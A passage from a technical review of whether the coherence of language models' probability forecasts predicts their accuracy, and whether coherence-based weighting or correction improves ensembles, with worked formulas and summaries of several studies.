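The last row is closest to the situation of an ensemble builder, who wouldn't combine a frontier model with one that barely works. Among Feng's text-generating models, which differed less in accuracy than the full group, the correlation was about 0.48, and the data are compatible with no correlation. Dropping the weakest models from a sample usually shrinks a correlation.

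General ability is an obvious common cause of coherence and accuracy, since a better model makes fewer arithmetic slips and also knows more about the world. Fluri and colleagues saw something similar in chess, where they could change ability directly. When they gave the engine Leela eight times as much search, which makes it play better, the number of inconsistent evaluations fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

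Paleka and colleagues acknowledge the problem and partially test for it by comparing their forecasters' Brier scores with error rates on MMLU, a broad exam for language models. The correlations were 0.55 on the site questions and 0.38 on the news questions, both lower than those for the combined coherence scores. Coherence had a correlation as high as 0.85 on the site questions. If coherence and accuracy were linked only through the ability that MMLU measures, coherence could not predict accuracy better than MMLU does. The results therefore count in favour of coherence, but MMLU is a rough measure of ability and the study had only 14 forecasters, so a better measure might still explain the whole correlation.

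GPT-OSS-120B doesn't fit the simplest version of the general-ability explanation either. It was more coherent about stock returns than several newer and stronger models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Andrews and Sarkar ran every model at its provider's default reasoning settings, so the difference may be due more to the settings than to the models.

However, models that reason more are not reliably more coherent. In Potash's study, the two most coherent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, used only 400 to 500 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro used about 16,900 and came third. When different wordings of one question led a model to reason for longer, its answers were no more coherent. The poker researchers suspected that mental effort might explain the link between coherence and accuracy in people, but these results don't support that explanation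 for models, at least if the length of a model's reasoning measures its effort.

If general ability explains the correlation, coherence can still help rank new models before any outcomes are known, but it adds little for someone who already has a good leaderboard.

### From the better model to the better answer

Even a perfect ranking of models is a weak guide to which one will forecast a single question best. In FutureSearch's comparison, four agents behind the leader had Brier scores within 0.004 of each other, a gap too small to detect with 1,430 questions. For that to be so, the difference between two agents' squared errors must have a standard deviation of about 0.08 or more across questions. If those differences roughly follow a bell curve, the better of two such agents gives the better forecast on only about 52 percent of questions.

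Weights therefore need to use coherence on the question itself, which also worked better with people. Potash found that within each of the seven models, answers with larger gaps had larger errors, with correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. A model's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the gap was above 0.5 as when it was at most 0.1. Potash points out that part of this relationship is automatic, since two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

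A second problem matters more for an ensemble. Suppose two models are coherent and accurate on every easy question, and incoherent and inaccurate on every hard one. Within each model, incoherence predicts error very well. But if chance decides which model is more incoherent on a given hard question, we can't use their coherence scores to decide which one to weight more heavily, though we can still use them to identify hard questions.

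The relevant test is whether the more coherent models are closer to the truth when several models answer the same question. Potash gave all seven models the same items, so the data for a first test already exist, but the published correlations compare each model only with itself.

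## Does coherence weighting improve an ensemble of different models?

Searches of arXiv and the web in early December 2026 found no study that weighted several language models by the coherence of their probabilities and scored the combined forecast against outcomes. The nearest evidence, from studies that combine models in other ways, suggests that unequal weights can be more accurate than a plain average, but that the best weights depend on how differently the models err, which a coherence score doesn't measure.

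### Coherent models can make an incoherent ensemble

The closest study, Kotawala's *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026), examines correction rather than weighting. It gave four language models 1,876 sets of linked questions, drawn from Paleka and colleagues and the prediction market Polymarket. Within each set, different models answered different questions, as specialist agents in a larger system might. After correction, each model's own answers were coherent, but 33 to 94 percent of the combined sets of answers were not, depending on the logical relation between the questions.

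In one case, four agents each estimated the chance that the largest US stock-market launch by an AI startup in 2026 would come from a different part of the industry: infrastructure, model labs, applications or everything else. Each agent saw only its own question, and the four probabilities added up to 2.50 instead of 1. A single probability is always coherent, so every agent had an incoherence score of zero and coherence weighting would have weighted them equally.

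Kotawala repaired the assembled sets by moving each one to the nearest coherent set, without favouring some models over others. An ensemble can also avoid the problem by having every model answer every question, since an average of coherent sets is coherent. With four models, that takes four times as many calls.

Hess and Levine describe a way to merge experts who are each coherent but have answered different questions. They put all the experts' answers in one list, as if a single incoherent judge had given them, and find the probability distribution nearest to the whole list. Suppose one expert gives Adams 0.50 and Brown 0.20, and another gives Brown 0.30 and "Adams or Brown" 0.90. Averaging the answers to each question gives 0.50, 0.25 and 0.90, which is incoherent. With squared distance, the merged forecast minimises

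(a − 0.50)² + (b − 0.20)² + (b − 0.30)² + (a + b − 0.90)²,

where a and b are the probabilities for Adams and Brown. The solution is 0.56 for Adams, 0.28 for Brown and 0.84 for the pair.

If all the experts answer the same questions, this method averages their forecasts with equal weights. Squared distance gives the plain average, while the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives either the plain average or the average of the log-odds, depending on its direction. For forecasts of 0.50 and 0.90, the plain average is 0.70, and averaging the log-odds gives 0.75. Merging therefore extends equal weighting to experts who answer different questions, but it gives no reason to trust one expert more than another.

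### The plain average and its rivals

Simple combinations of models did well early on. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) asked twelve models 31 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024. The models' median forecast was more accurate than always answering 50 percent, and did not differ significantly in accuracy from the median forecast of the tournament's 925 human entrants. However, with only 31 questions, the study could have missed a sizeable difference. The models also shared a bias toward yes, as their average forecast was well above 50 percent although only about half of the events happened.

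More recent studies find that learned weights can beat equal ones. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) formed 1,121 pairs of models using data from ForecastBench, a benchmark that collects models' forecasts before the outcomes are known. Both models in each pair were less accurate than the best model in their comparison group.

| Result for the pair | Plain average | Learned weights |
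|---|---|---|
| Matched or beat the best model in the group | 6.2% | 28.1% |
| Matched or beat both of its own members | 65.7% | 95.7% |

Some of this advantage may not come from weighting. The learned weights did not have to add up to 1, so they could also lower forecasts that were generally too high. In a control experiment, recalibrating single models could not generally explain the gains, but the plain average was not recalibrated. The researchers also split the questions into training and test halves at random instead of by date, so the weights could be learned from events that happened after the ones they were tested on.

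Ensembles of more than two models brought little further benefit. With learned weights, at least one pair matched or beat the best model in 11 of the 16 groups, compared with 12 groups for ensembles of three and 11 for ensembles of four or five.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) used a stricter split. It derived the weights from 160 earlier questions and tested them on 94 questions that resolved after the training data of all 15 models ended.

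| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Median | 0.343 |
| Plain average | 0.313 |
| Small neural network | 0.264 |
| Always answering 0.5 | 0.250 |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |

Logistic regression, which learns one weight per model, cut the plain average's error by 23 percent. But the plain average was worse than always answering 0.5, so most of that gain could have come just from making the forecasts less confident. The regression's forecasts did contain some real information, since they gave a true statement a higher probability than a false one 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the plain average. The regression beat the plain average on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its advantage came from doing much better on a minority of them.

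The size of a model's regression weight had almost no correlation with its accuracy (−0.08). It had a correlation of 0.48 with how independent the model's errors were, though with 15 models this falls just short of statistical significance. Nine of the weights were negative, so a higher forecast from one of those models lowered the combined forecast. Coherence weights can never be negative, and they don't account for how one model's errors relate to another's.

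Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, give a formula for what makes an extra forecast useful. Let g be an existing forecast, such as a market price, f a language model's forecast and y the outcome. If we move a fraction λ of the way from g to f, the expected squared error changes by

2λ E[(f − g)(g − y)] + λ² E[(f − g)²].

Adding f to g can improve accuracy even if f is the worse forecast. f only has to be lower than g often enough when g is too high, and higher often enough when g is too low. In a test of four language models on 4,974 questions, the best model's Brier score after calibration was 25 percent worse than that of the existing forecasts, but adding the models still improved those forecasts by 3.35 percent (95 percent interval 1.80 to 4.90).

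Combining models doesn't always help. In a tournament where models predicted the success of new ventures, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that ensembles generally did no better than the best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that adding weaker models usually made the predictions worse. When a user knows in advance which model is best, coherence weighting would have to beat that model as well as the plain average to be worthwhile.

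### Shared errors limit every weighting scheme

Averaging works because errors cancel, but language models make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

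A short formula shows what this does to an ensemble. Suppose the models' errors average zero, each model has an expected squared error of s², and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. For any weights w that add up to 1, the expected squared error of the combined forecast is

s² [ρ + (1 − ρ) Σw²].

The weights affect only the second term. With N models, Σw² is smallest when every weight is 1/N, so equal weighting is best when the models are equally accurate and equally correlated. No weights can bring the error below ρs². The table shows the error of an equally weighted ensemble as a share of one model's error.

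| Correlation ρ | 3 models | 15 models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| 0.39 | 59% | 43% | 39% |
| 0.65 | 77% | 67% | 65% |
| 0.77 | 85% | 79% | 77% |

The three positive correlations in the table come from real models on different tasks. The lowest, 0.39, is from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), in which nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. At that correlation, nine judges are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent ones, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

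Kohli also estimated how accurate the panel would have been if the judges had erred independently. The real panel's accuracy was 8 to 22 percentage points lower, depending on the task. Established weighting methods closed at most 11 percent of that gap, even when they had access to the correct answers. This result is discouraging for coherence weights, which use much less information, although it concerns votes rather than probabilities.

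The correlation of about 0.65 comes from *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), in which 15 small models made rough numerical estimates. The ordinary correlation between two models' average errors was 0.83, but a few questions with extreme answers inflated it, and more robust measures gave 0.64 to 0.67. Repeated answers from one model varied almost independently around that model's average for the question. Averaging more samples from a model can therefore remove its random variation, but not the errors it shares with other models.

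*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found the highest correlation, 0.77, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 forecasting questions. This figure overstates how many mistakes the models share, because Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome. If two forecasters both correctly give a 30 percent chance of rain, their errors are identical whether or not it rains, but neither has made a mistake. No weighting scheme can remove this shared random error from a Brier score. However, the models also shared a real bias, with all three giving probabilities that were 0.07 to 0.14 too high on average.

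The same limit appears outside language models. According to *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), averaging the 28 models in a COVID-19 forecasting project reduced error by 34 percent, but would have reduced it by 97 percent if the models had been unbiased and their errors uncorrelated.

Real models also differ in accuracy, so weights could help more than the formula suggests. But Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even after adjusting for the company that made them, and that newer models may be converging. If the more coherent models are also the more accurate ones, weighting by coherence may concentrate the ensemble on models that make the same mistakes.

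### When a discount costs more than it gains

A coherence weight can exaggerate a small difference in accuracy. The 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested had arbitrage profits between 0.002 and 0.199, but their Brier scores differed by at most 0.019. Suppose we use arbitrage profit in place of ι in the exponential function, with β = 10. The most coherent model then gets a weight of exp(−0.02), or 0.98, and the least coherent gets exp(−1.99), or 0.14. In an ensemble of those two, the more coherent model gets 88 percent of the total weight and the other gets 12 percent.

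These weights are illustrative rather than measured. The real discount would probably be larger, because ι is always at least as large as the arbitrage profit on the same answers. With 14 answers, an arbitrage profit of 0.199 could mean an ι as high as 0.745, which would reduce the weight to 0.0006.

Whether the discount helps depends on how much the two models disagree. If their Brier scores are B₁ and B₂, their weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1, and D is the average squared difference between their forecasts, the Brier score of the combination is exactly

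w₁B₁ + w₂B₂ − w₁w₂D.

The last term, the benefit of diversity, is largest when the weights are equal, so discounting the weaker model improves the first part of the formula but gives up some of this benefit. An 88–12 split does worse than equal weights whenever D is more than about 2.65 times the gap between the two Brier scores. The table expresses this threshold as a typical disagreement between forecasts, √D.

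| Gap in Brier score | Equal weights beat the 88–12 split if the forecasts typically differ by more than |
|---|---|
| 0.019 | 22 percentage points |
| 0.010 | 16 points |
| 0.005 | 12 points |
| 0.002 | 7 points |
| 0 | 0 points |

The relevant gap in accuracy is the one left after correction, which is probably smaller than 0.019 if the less coherent model was also the less accurate one. A user can calculate D before any outcome is known, and so can work out how large a gap would justify a given discount.

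In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) found a model that contributed more to an ensemble than its own accuracy suggested. They had five models forecast 113 events, then tested all 101 possible ensembles of five forecasts with no more than three from any one model. The best ensemble used two forecasts from a fine-tuned version of GPT-OSS-120B and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

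Grok 4 ranked third in individual accuracy but was the hardest to replace. The best team without it scored 1.7 points lower, on a scale where always answering 50 percent earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Removing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because each could largely replace the other. The researchers chose and scored the teams on the same questions and reported no confidence intervals, so the exact figures are uncertain. If Grok 4 had also been slightly less coherent than the others, strong coherence weights would have discarded much of its contribution.

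A model that disagrees with the others is not necessarily useful. *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) found that the choice of models could matter more than their number, but that choosing the most dissimilar ones did not consistently improve predictions. Giving a model less weight is easiest to justify when it is much worse than the others. In *AGORA* (2026), which weights language models that grade other systems' output, the advantage of weighting over a plain average grew as the graders' reliability became more uneven.

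### Weights that reward agreement

Several other methods set weights without known outcomes, but most rely on agreement between models. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) first works out the best weights when each model's accuracy is known. If models choose between two answers and err independently, a model that is right with probability x should get a weight of ln(x/(1 − x)), so equally accurate models should get equal weights. The weight is 1.39 for a model that is right 80 percent of the time and 0.41 for one that is right 60 percent of the time.

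The researchers then estimate the accuracies from how the models' answers correlate, without an answer key. The basic idea works with three models and two possible answers. If errors are independent and models i and j agree a fraction a of the time, then

2a − 1 = (2xᵢ − 1)(2xⱼ − 1).

Three models form three pairs, so there are three equations for the three unknown accuracies. Suppose the accuracies are 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. The first model then agrees with the second 62 percent of the time and with the third 56 percent, while the second and third agree 54 percent. Solving the equations recovers the three accuracies, as long as every model does better than chance.

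Shared errors can reverse the ranking. Suppose the second and third models share some training data and therefore agree 60 percent of the time instead of 54, and nothing else changes. The same equations then give accuracies of 0.69, 0.82 and 0.66 for the three models, so the best model appears clearly worse than the second. Ai and colleagues extend their theory to models whose errors are not independent, and their methods outperformed majority voting in all their tests. But a method that learns only from the models' answers cannot detect a mistake that all of them make, a limitation *AGORA* acknowledges.

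A model's incoherence score depends only on its own answers, so a model gains no weight merely by agreeing with the others. This is the best reason to try coherence weighting on language models, which often make the same errors. The method can still miss those shared errors.

Several other methods are easy to mistake for coherence weighting:

- CoRE, from Zeng, Yu and colleagues, in *Harnessing Consistency for Robust Test-Time LLM Ensemble*, combines models while they are generating text. It gives less weight to tokens on which the models disagree sharply and favours models whose output is close to that of the others.
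- EARCP and Collaborative Entropy also use agreement between models, not the rules of probability.
- *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) estimates each model's reliability from agreement alone and uses it to weight the models' answer distributions.
- *Who can we trust?* (2026) comes closer to coherence weighting. It is for models that compare texts in pairs, and it estimates a reliability value for each model because some give noisier or less consistent probabilities than others. It estimates these values together with the combined ranking of the texts, so they are not a measure of each model's coherence on its own.

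Methods that drop forecasts at odds with the forecaster's own arguments use a different meaning of coherence.

Weights computed without known outcomes can fail to improve an ensemble. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) weighted language models either by the entropy of their predictions, a measure of uncertainty, or by their distance from the ensemble's prediction. Neither method beat equal weights on unfamiliar text.

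### A fair test

A direct test of coherence weighting needs several models, questions with known outcomes, and a few questions linked to each of those. ForecastBench is a promising source because it includes combination questions, such as whether it will rain in both of two cities, or in the first but not the second. Peng and colleagues used data covering 313 model set-ups and forecasts from July 2024 to June 2026.

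Each model should answer every linked question in a separate session, with the same prompt and no access to the other models' forecasts. Forecasts already collected may not meet these conditions, but *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) asked models linked ForecastBench questions both separately and in a single chat. Independence also matters for accuracy. When Tiwari and colleagues showed the models the existing forecast first, the potential gain from combining it with the models' own forecasts fell by about half.

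The questions should resolve after every model's training data ends. Douven found a correlation of only 0.53 between the models' ranking on all questions and their ranking on questions that met this condition. If outcomes leaked into the training data, weights based on past accuracy would be distorted most, because they would reward models for remembering those outcomes.

The linked sets should include at least one rule that a model can't satisfy by always giving the same answer. Researchers should also check that the recorded outcomes obey the rules. If a question about "A or B" resolves "no" even though A happened, correction may move a good forecast away from the recorded outcome. Kotawala suspects that a few such errors explain why correction produced only a borderline improvement on "A or B" questions.

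The researchers should choose β and the weighting function on earlier questions, using only outcomes that were known when the later forecasts were made, and then keep both fixed. A moderate β is the natural starting point. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), which weights models by their scores on test questions, found that moderately sharp weights improved performance but very sharp ones could put too much weight on a few models.

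Coherence weighting should then face five rivals on the same later questions.

| Rival | What beating it would show |
|---|---|
| Plain average of raw answers | The whole procedure improves accuracy |
| Median of raw answers | The gain is more than protection from outliers |
| Plain average of corrected answers | The weights help, and not only the correction |
| Weights from past accuracy | Coherence can replace a track record |
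| Repeated answers to the main question, with the same number of calls | The linked questions are worth their cost |

The last comparison matters because coherence weighting requires many model calls. With five models and four linked questions, one forecast takes 20 calls. A forecaster could instead use those calls to ask each model the main question four times, which can improve a forecast even without coherence weighting. They could also ask 20 different models once each, though the models' shared errors would limit the benefit.

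Another control would be to shuffle the coherence weights randomly among the models. If the shuffled weights did just as well, weighting by coherence would not be favoring the better forecasts. The researchers should also test one ensemble of models with similar ability and another that includes a much weaker model. If weighting helped only in the second ensemble, they could get the same gain more simply by leaving out the weak model.

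The test would need many questions. If the ensembles have a Brier score of about 0.19 and weighting typically moves the combined forecast by 5 percentage points, the difference between the weighted and unweighted forecasts' squared errors has a standard deviation of about 0.044 per question. An 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement of 0.002, or about 1 percent, would then require roughly 3,700 independent questions. An improvement of 0.004 would require about 930. Linked questions, whose outcomes depend on one another, do not count separately towards these totals.

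## Is it better to correct incoherent answers than to discount them?

Correction is the better default, because it keeps every model's information and provably lowers the total squared error of the linked answers. But if only one of those answers matters, correction helps little and can make that answer worse. In the best test so far, moving a GPT-5.1 forecaster's answers to the nearest coherent set improved its Brier score by 2.8 percent, while averaging ten runs improved it by 6.6 percent. An ensemble can use both correction and discounting, because the discounting weights act on the errors that correction leaves behind.

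### Two experts and four ways to combine them

*Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* gives the example of two flu experts, Amira and Benito. Amira assigns a probability of 0.50 to a pandemic and 0.10 to no pandemic, while Benito assigns 0.20 and 0.60. Their probabilities add up to 0.60 and 0.80, so both are incoherent, with ι scores of 0.283 and 0.141. The exponential function with β = 10 would give Amira about 20 percent of the weight.

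| Treatment | Pandemic | No pandemic | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Discount only | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Correct only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Correct and discount | 0.38 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

Discounting alone leaves the group incoherent, but adding weights to a correction doesn't undo it.

The correction adds 0.20 to each of Amira's answers, as if both were equally doubtful. Minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence multiplies them by the same factor, which gives 0.83 and 0.17 rather than 0.70 and 0.30. Neither rule uses Amira's reasons. If the 0.10 came from careful study and the 0.50 was a guess, the best correction would be to keep the 0.10 and raise the 0.50 to 0.90. Language models can write down their reasoning, so a third option is to reconsider their answers in light of it.

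### A corrector that reads the reasoning

Yuan and colleagues built such a corrector. Their forecaster was GPT-5.1 with web search, which gave a probability and a short explanation for each question. Claude Opus 4.7 then wrote up to three kinds of linked question:

- the opposite of the original question
- two or more alternatives that, with the original, cover every possible outcome exactly once (a partition)
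- a chain of events in which each one implies the next, such as winning by 5 percent and winning by 1 percent.

Another model checked the logic and approved 1,580 of 1,581 opposites and 1,562 of 1,587 chains, but only 369 of 404 partitions. The researchers reviewed 50 approved sets of each kind by hand and found no mistakes, though with samples this small, up to about 6 percent of each kind could still be faulty. The average group had 7.2 questions, including the original.

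GPT-5.1 answered each question in a group separately. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then received the questions, probabilities and explanations for the whole group and answered "yes" or "no" to one question at a time. The new forecast was its probability of answering "yes" divided by its total probability of answering "yes" or "no".

The researchers trained the smaller model to minimise

0.33 × Brier score + 0.34 × distance + 0.33 × violations.

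The Brier score covers only the original questions, because most of the linked ones have no recorded outcome. The distance is the mean squared change from GPT-5.1's forecasts, which discourages large revisions. For opposites and partitions, the violations are the squared gaps between the sum of the probabilities and 1. For chains, they are five times the amount by which a narrower event's probability exceeds a broader one's. Because of the Brier term, this corrector needs resolved questions to learn from, unlike coherence weights and nearest-set correction.

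The test questions came from ForecastBench and appeared between May 10 and July 5, 2026, after the smaller model's release. Of these, 243 came from prediction markets and 1,344 were based on datasets such as economic statistics, and each group counted for half of the score. The Brier score fell 9.3 percent, from 0.1517 to 0.1375 (11.1 percent on market questions and 7.7 percent on dataset questions). The three measures of incoherence fell by 83 to 90 percent.

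### Which part of the method improved accuracy?

Yuan and colleagues also ran versions of the corrector with one part missing, along with several simpler methods.

| Method | Uses linked questions | Uses reasoning text | Trained on outcomes | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained corrector, no penalty for violations | Yes | Yes | Yes | −9.7% |
| Trained corrector | Yes | Yes | Yes | −9.3% |
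| Corrector trained on ten runs of the same question | No | Yes | Yes | −8.9% |
| Plain average of ten runs | No | No | No | −6.6% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1, given the reasoning | Yes | Yes | No | −5.8% |
| Nearest-set correction | Yes | No | No | −2.8% |
| Trained corrector without the reasoning | Yes | No | Yes | −2.7% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1, told to make the answers coherent | Yes | No | No | +4.0% |

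The full corrector was significantly more accurate than the last three methods, but not significantly more accurate than any of the other four. For example, its lead over the plain average of ten runs had a p-value of 0.21, so a gap that large could easily arise by chance.

The reasoning text made the biggest difference. Without it, the trained corrector did no better than nearest-set correction, which requires no training. Removing either the linked questions or the penalty for violations hardly affected accuracy but left the forecasts much less coherent. Yuan and colleagues conclude that improving both accuracy and coherence requires all three ingredients. For accuracy alone, their results favour having a trained model reread the reasoning, but provide little evidence that making the forecasts coherent helped.

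In the last row, untrained GPT-5.1 was asked to correct its own numbers. It made every group of answers perfectly coherent, but the forecasts for the original questions became worse. The theorem that correction lowers total squared error applies only to the nearest coherent set, and a model may choose a different one. GPT-5.1 improved the forecasts when it received the explanations, but in that test the researchers didn't tell it to satisfy the rules, so either the explanations or the change in instructions could account for the difference.

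Simple recalibration doesn't explain the corrector's gain. Pushing all the forecasts away from 0.5 by a fixed formula made them 1.7 percent worse, and pulling them towards the average of their group improved them by only 0.9 percent.

None of these comparisons tests coherence weighting, because they all start from a single forecaster and so have no ensemble members to weight. They do show that repeated sampling is a strong alternative to correction, since running one question ten times helped more than adjusting about seven linked answers to the nearest coherent set.

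Averaging and correction also remove different kinds of incoherence. Averaging ten runs reduced the squared violation by 76 percent for opposites but by only 21 percent for partitions. If random variation between runs were the only cause, averaging ten independent runs would have removed 90 percent, which implies that random variation accounts for about 85 percent of the violation for opposites but only about a quarter for partitions. Even after averaging, the probabilities in a partition typically added up to about 0.42 more or less than 1. Averaging first and then correcting might therefore do better than either alone. The researchers had ten runs of every linked question but report no test of this combination.

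### When the linked answer is the worse one

Nearest-set correction gained so little partly because some of the linked answers were poor. GPT-5.1's Brier score was 0.1517 on the original questions but 0.1765 on their opposites. A coherent forecaster would score the same on both, because the probability of an event determines the probability of its opposite.

The formula for combining two models also works for combining these two answers. If a share w of the new forecast comes from the opposite question, its Brier score is

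(1 − w) × 0.1517 + w × 0.1765 − w(1 − w) × 0.0468,

where 0.0468 is the average squared gap between the two answers.

| Share given to the opposite question | Brier score on the original question |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1517 |
| 24% | 0.1491 |
| 50% | 0.1524 |

Nearest-set correction with only these two questions amounts to a 50–50 split, which makes the original forecast slightly worse. The total still falls, as the theorem requires, because the forecast for the opposite question improves from 0.1765 to 0.1524. The full correction did better on the original questions because it also used the chains and partitions.

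The best split, 76 to 24, improves the original forecast by 1.7 percent. Finding this split required known outcomes, but a user with some resolved questions could estimate it in advance. Giving the direct answer more than an equal share is also a form of weighting, but it weights answers from one model rather than from different models.

### Betting a forecaster against itself

Paleka and colleagues had already found that correction could make forecasts more coherent without reliably making them more accurate. Their ArbitrageForecaster works in four steps:

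1. Write one or more questions that are logically linked to the original.
2. Ask the base forecaster each question separately.
3. Find the coherent prices that would earn a bettor the largest guaranteed profit against the forecaster's answers.
4. Return the price for the original question as the new forecast.

For a question and a rewording of it, step 3 averages the two answers' log-odds, so 0.50 and 0.60 become about 0.55. If there are several checks, the program applies them in turn and gives the running forecast more weight after each one, so that the last check doesn't outweigh the earlier ones.

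The researchers tested the method with GPT-4o-mini on their news questions. These are the results after one round, with violations on their arbitrage measure.

| Linked question | Violation of that rule | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite | 0.036 → 0.012 | 0.185 → 0.204 |
| Rewording | 0.013 → 0.006 | 0.185 → 0.176 |
| A second event, and the original given that it does or doesn't happen | 0.015 → 0.008 | 0.185 → 0.172 |

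All three versions became more coherent on the rule the researchers corrected for, but using the opposite question made the forecasts about 10 percent less accurate. It also made them less coherent on other rules. The average violation of P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) rose from 0.062 to 0.085, and to 0.131 after four rounds. GPT-4o-mini may have been worse at negated questions, as GPT-5.1 was.

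The other two versions improved the Brier score by 5 and 7 percent. The researchers didn't compare them with asking the original question several times and averaging the answers, so the improvement could come from averaging alone. Paleka and colleagues concluded that the method didn't reliably improve accuracy.

The new forecasts aren't fully coherent either. Suppose a question, its rewording and a rewording of the rewording get 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70. Correcting the first with the second gives about 0.55, but correcting the second with the third gives about 0.65, so the first two questions still conflict. Running the method on its own output reduces the conflict but is very expensive. One round with all ten checks takes 49 model calls per question, and every further round multiplies that by 49. Four rounds would take about 5.8 million calls and cost roughly $2,500 per question, even with a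 cheap model. Correcting a fixed set of answers all at once avoids this problem because one calculation produces all the new forecasts.

### Reconciling a thousand forecasts at once

FutureSearch reports small but more regular gains from the review behind its consistency scores. The reviewing model looks for causes that several questions share, settles on one view of each cause and adjusts the forecasts to fit it. FutureSearch's *World Modeling* gives the example of one question about OpenAI's revenue and another about when it will go public. If both depend on the same assumptions, the review makes those assumptions match across the two forecasts. These links are looser than the rules of probability, so no theorem guarantees that the changes help.

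FutureSearch scored the revised forecasts of the same nine research agents against the outcomes. The reviewer worked in date order, so a forecast couldn't draw on later questions. All nine agents' Brier scores improved by 0.0003 to 0.0031, and four of the gains were statistically significant.

| Agent | Improvement in Brier score | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0031 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0027 | Yes |
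| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0026 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's own agent software | 0.0017 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with Anthropic's own agent software | 0.0014 | No |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0003 | No |
| Three other agents | 0.0003 to 0.0014 | No |

The largest of these gains is about 2 percent of the roughly 0.15 Brier score that FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) reports for Claude Opus 4.8 on this benchmark. The review left most forecasts unchanged because they had no related questions. The average gain among the forecasts it changed was 0.0048, which implies that it changed roughly a third of all forecasts.

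Less consistent agents gained more, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 between how far the reviewer moved an agent's forecasts and how much they improved. FutureSearch takes this to mean that inconsistency shows how much room an agent has for improvement. But if the reviewer was adding its own knowledge, the weakest agents would also have gained most. The nine results also aren't independent, because all the agents answered the same questions and went through the same kind of review.

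The review costs a few dollars for a whole benchmark run, compared with a few thousand for the research, according to FutureSearch's *The shared world model behind every forecast*. A gain of 0.001 may be worth a few dollars even though it wouldn't be worth doubling the research budget.

However, correction can make the errors of an ensemble's members more alike. FutureSearch advises users to switch the review off when they run the same question several times, because it pulls later answers towards earlier ones. Reconciling all the members with one shared pool of forecasts would have a similar effect. It is safer to correct each member against its own answers and combine the members afterwards.

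### Coherent answers that were much less accurate

*Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) shows that a method can produce very bad results when it chooses the wrong one of two conflicting answers. The study tested two systems that assign probabilities to a list of labels. Jev is a commercial service, and Laya is a small model with about 421 million parameters. The systems sorted 2,500 short texts from three datasets. One of these, CLINC150, consists of user requests and has 150 labels in ten broad categories.

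Joy obtained the probabilities in two ways. The direct method asks a system to choose among all the labels at once. The other method asks for the probability of each broad category, then for the probability of each label within every category, and multiplies them:

P(label) = P(category) × P(label given category).

The rebuilt probabilities always add up to 1 and agree with the category probabilities. The table shows how often the most probable label was correct.

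| Dataset | System | Direct | Rebuilt | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | Jev | 72.2% | 60.4% | −11.8 |
| CLINC150 | Jev | 91.0% | 68.1% | −22.9 |
| MASSIVE | Jev | 83.3% | 66.9% | −16.4 |
| TREC | Laya | 28.8% | 34.4% | +5.6 |
| CLINC150 | Laya | 23.1% | 44.4% | +21.3 |
| MASSIVE | Laya | 23.8% | 33.0% | +9.2 |

Rebuilding lowered Jev's accuracy and raised Laya's on every dataset. One CLINC150 request is for help paying an electricity bill. Jev's direct answer gave the correct label, "pay bill", a probability of 1. The dataset puts that label under banking, but when Joy asked about broad categories, Jev favoured "utility" and gave banking zero. The rebuilt probability of "pay bill" was therefore also zero, and the most probable label became "calculator". Rebuilding corrected Laya's error on a request to transfer seventy dollars. Laya's direct answer was "greeting", but the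 rebuilt probability of the correct label, "transfer", was 0.997.

This doesn't contradict the theorem about correction, because rebuilding discards the direct answers, while nearest-set correction finds a compromise between them and the others. The result does show that we can't use coherence to decide which of two conflicting answers to trust. Jev's direct probabilities also add up to 1, so both methods give a valid distribution, and an incoherence score only measures how far apart the two distributions are.

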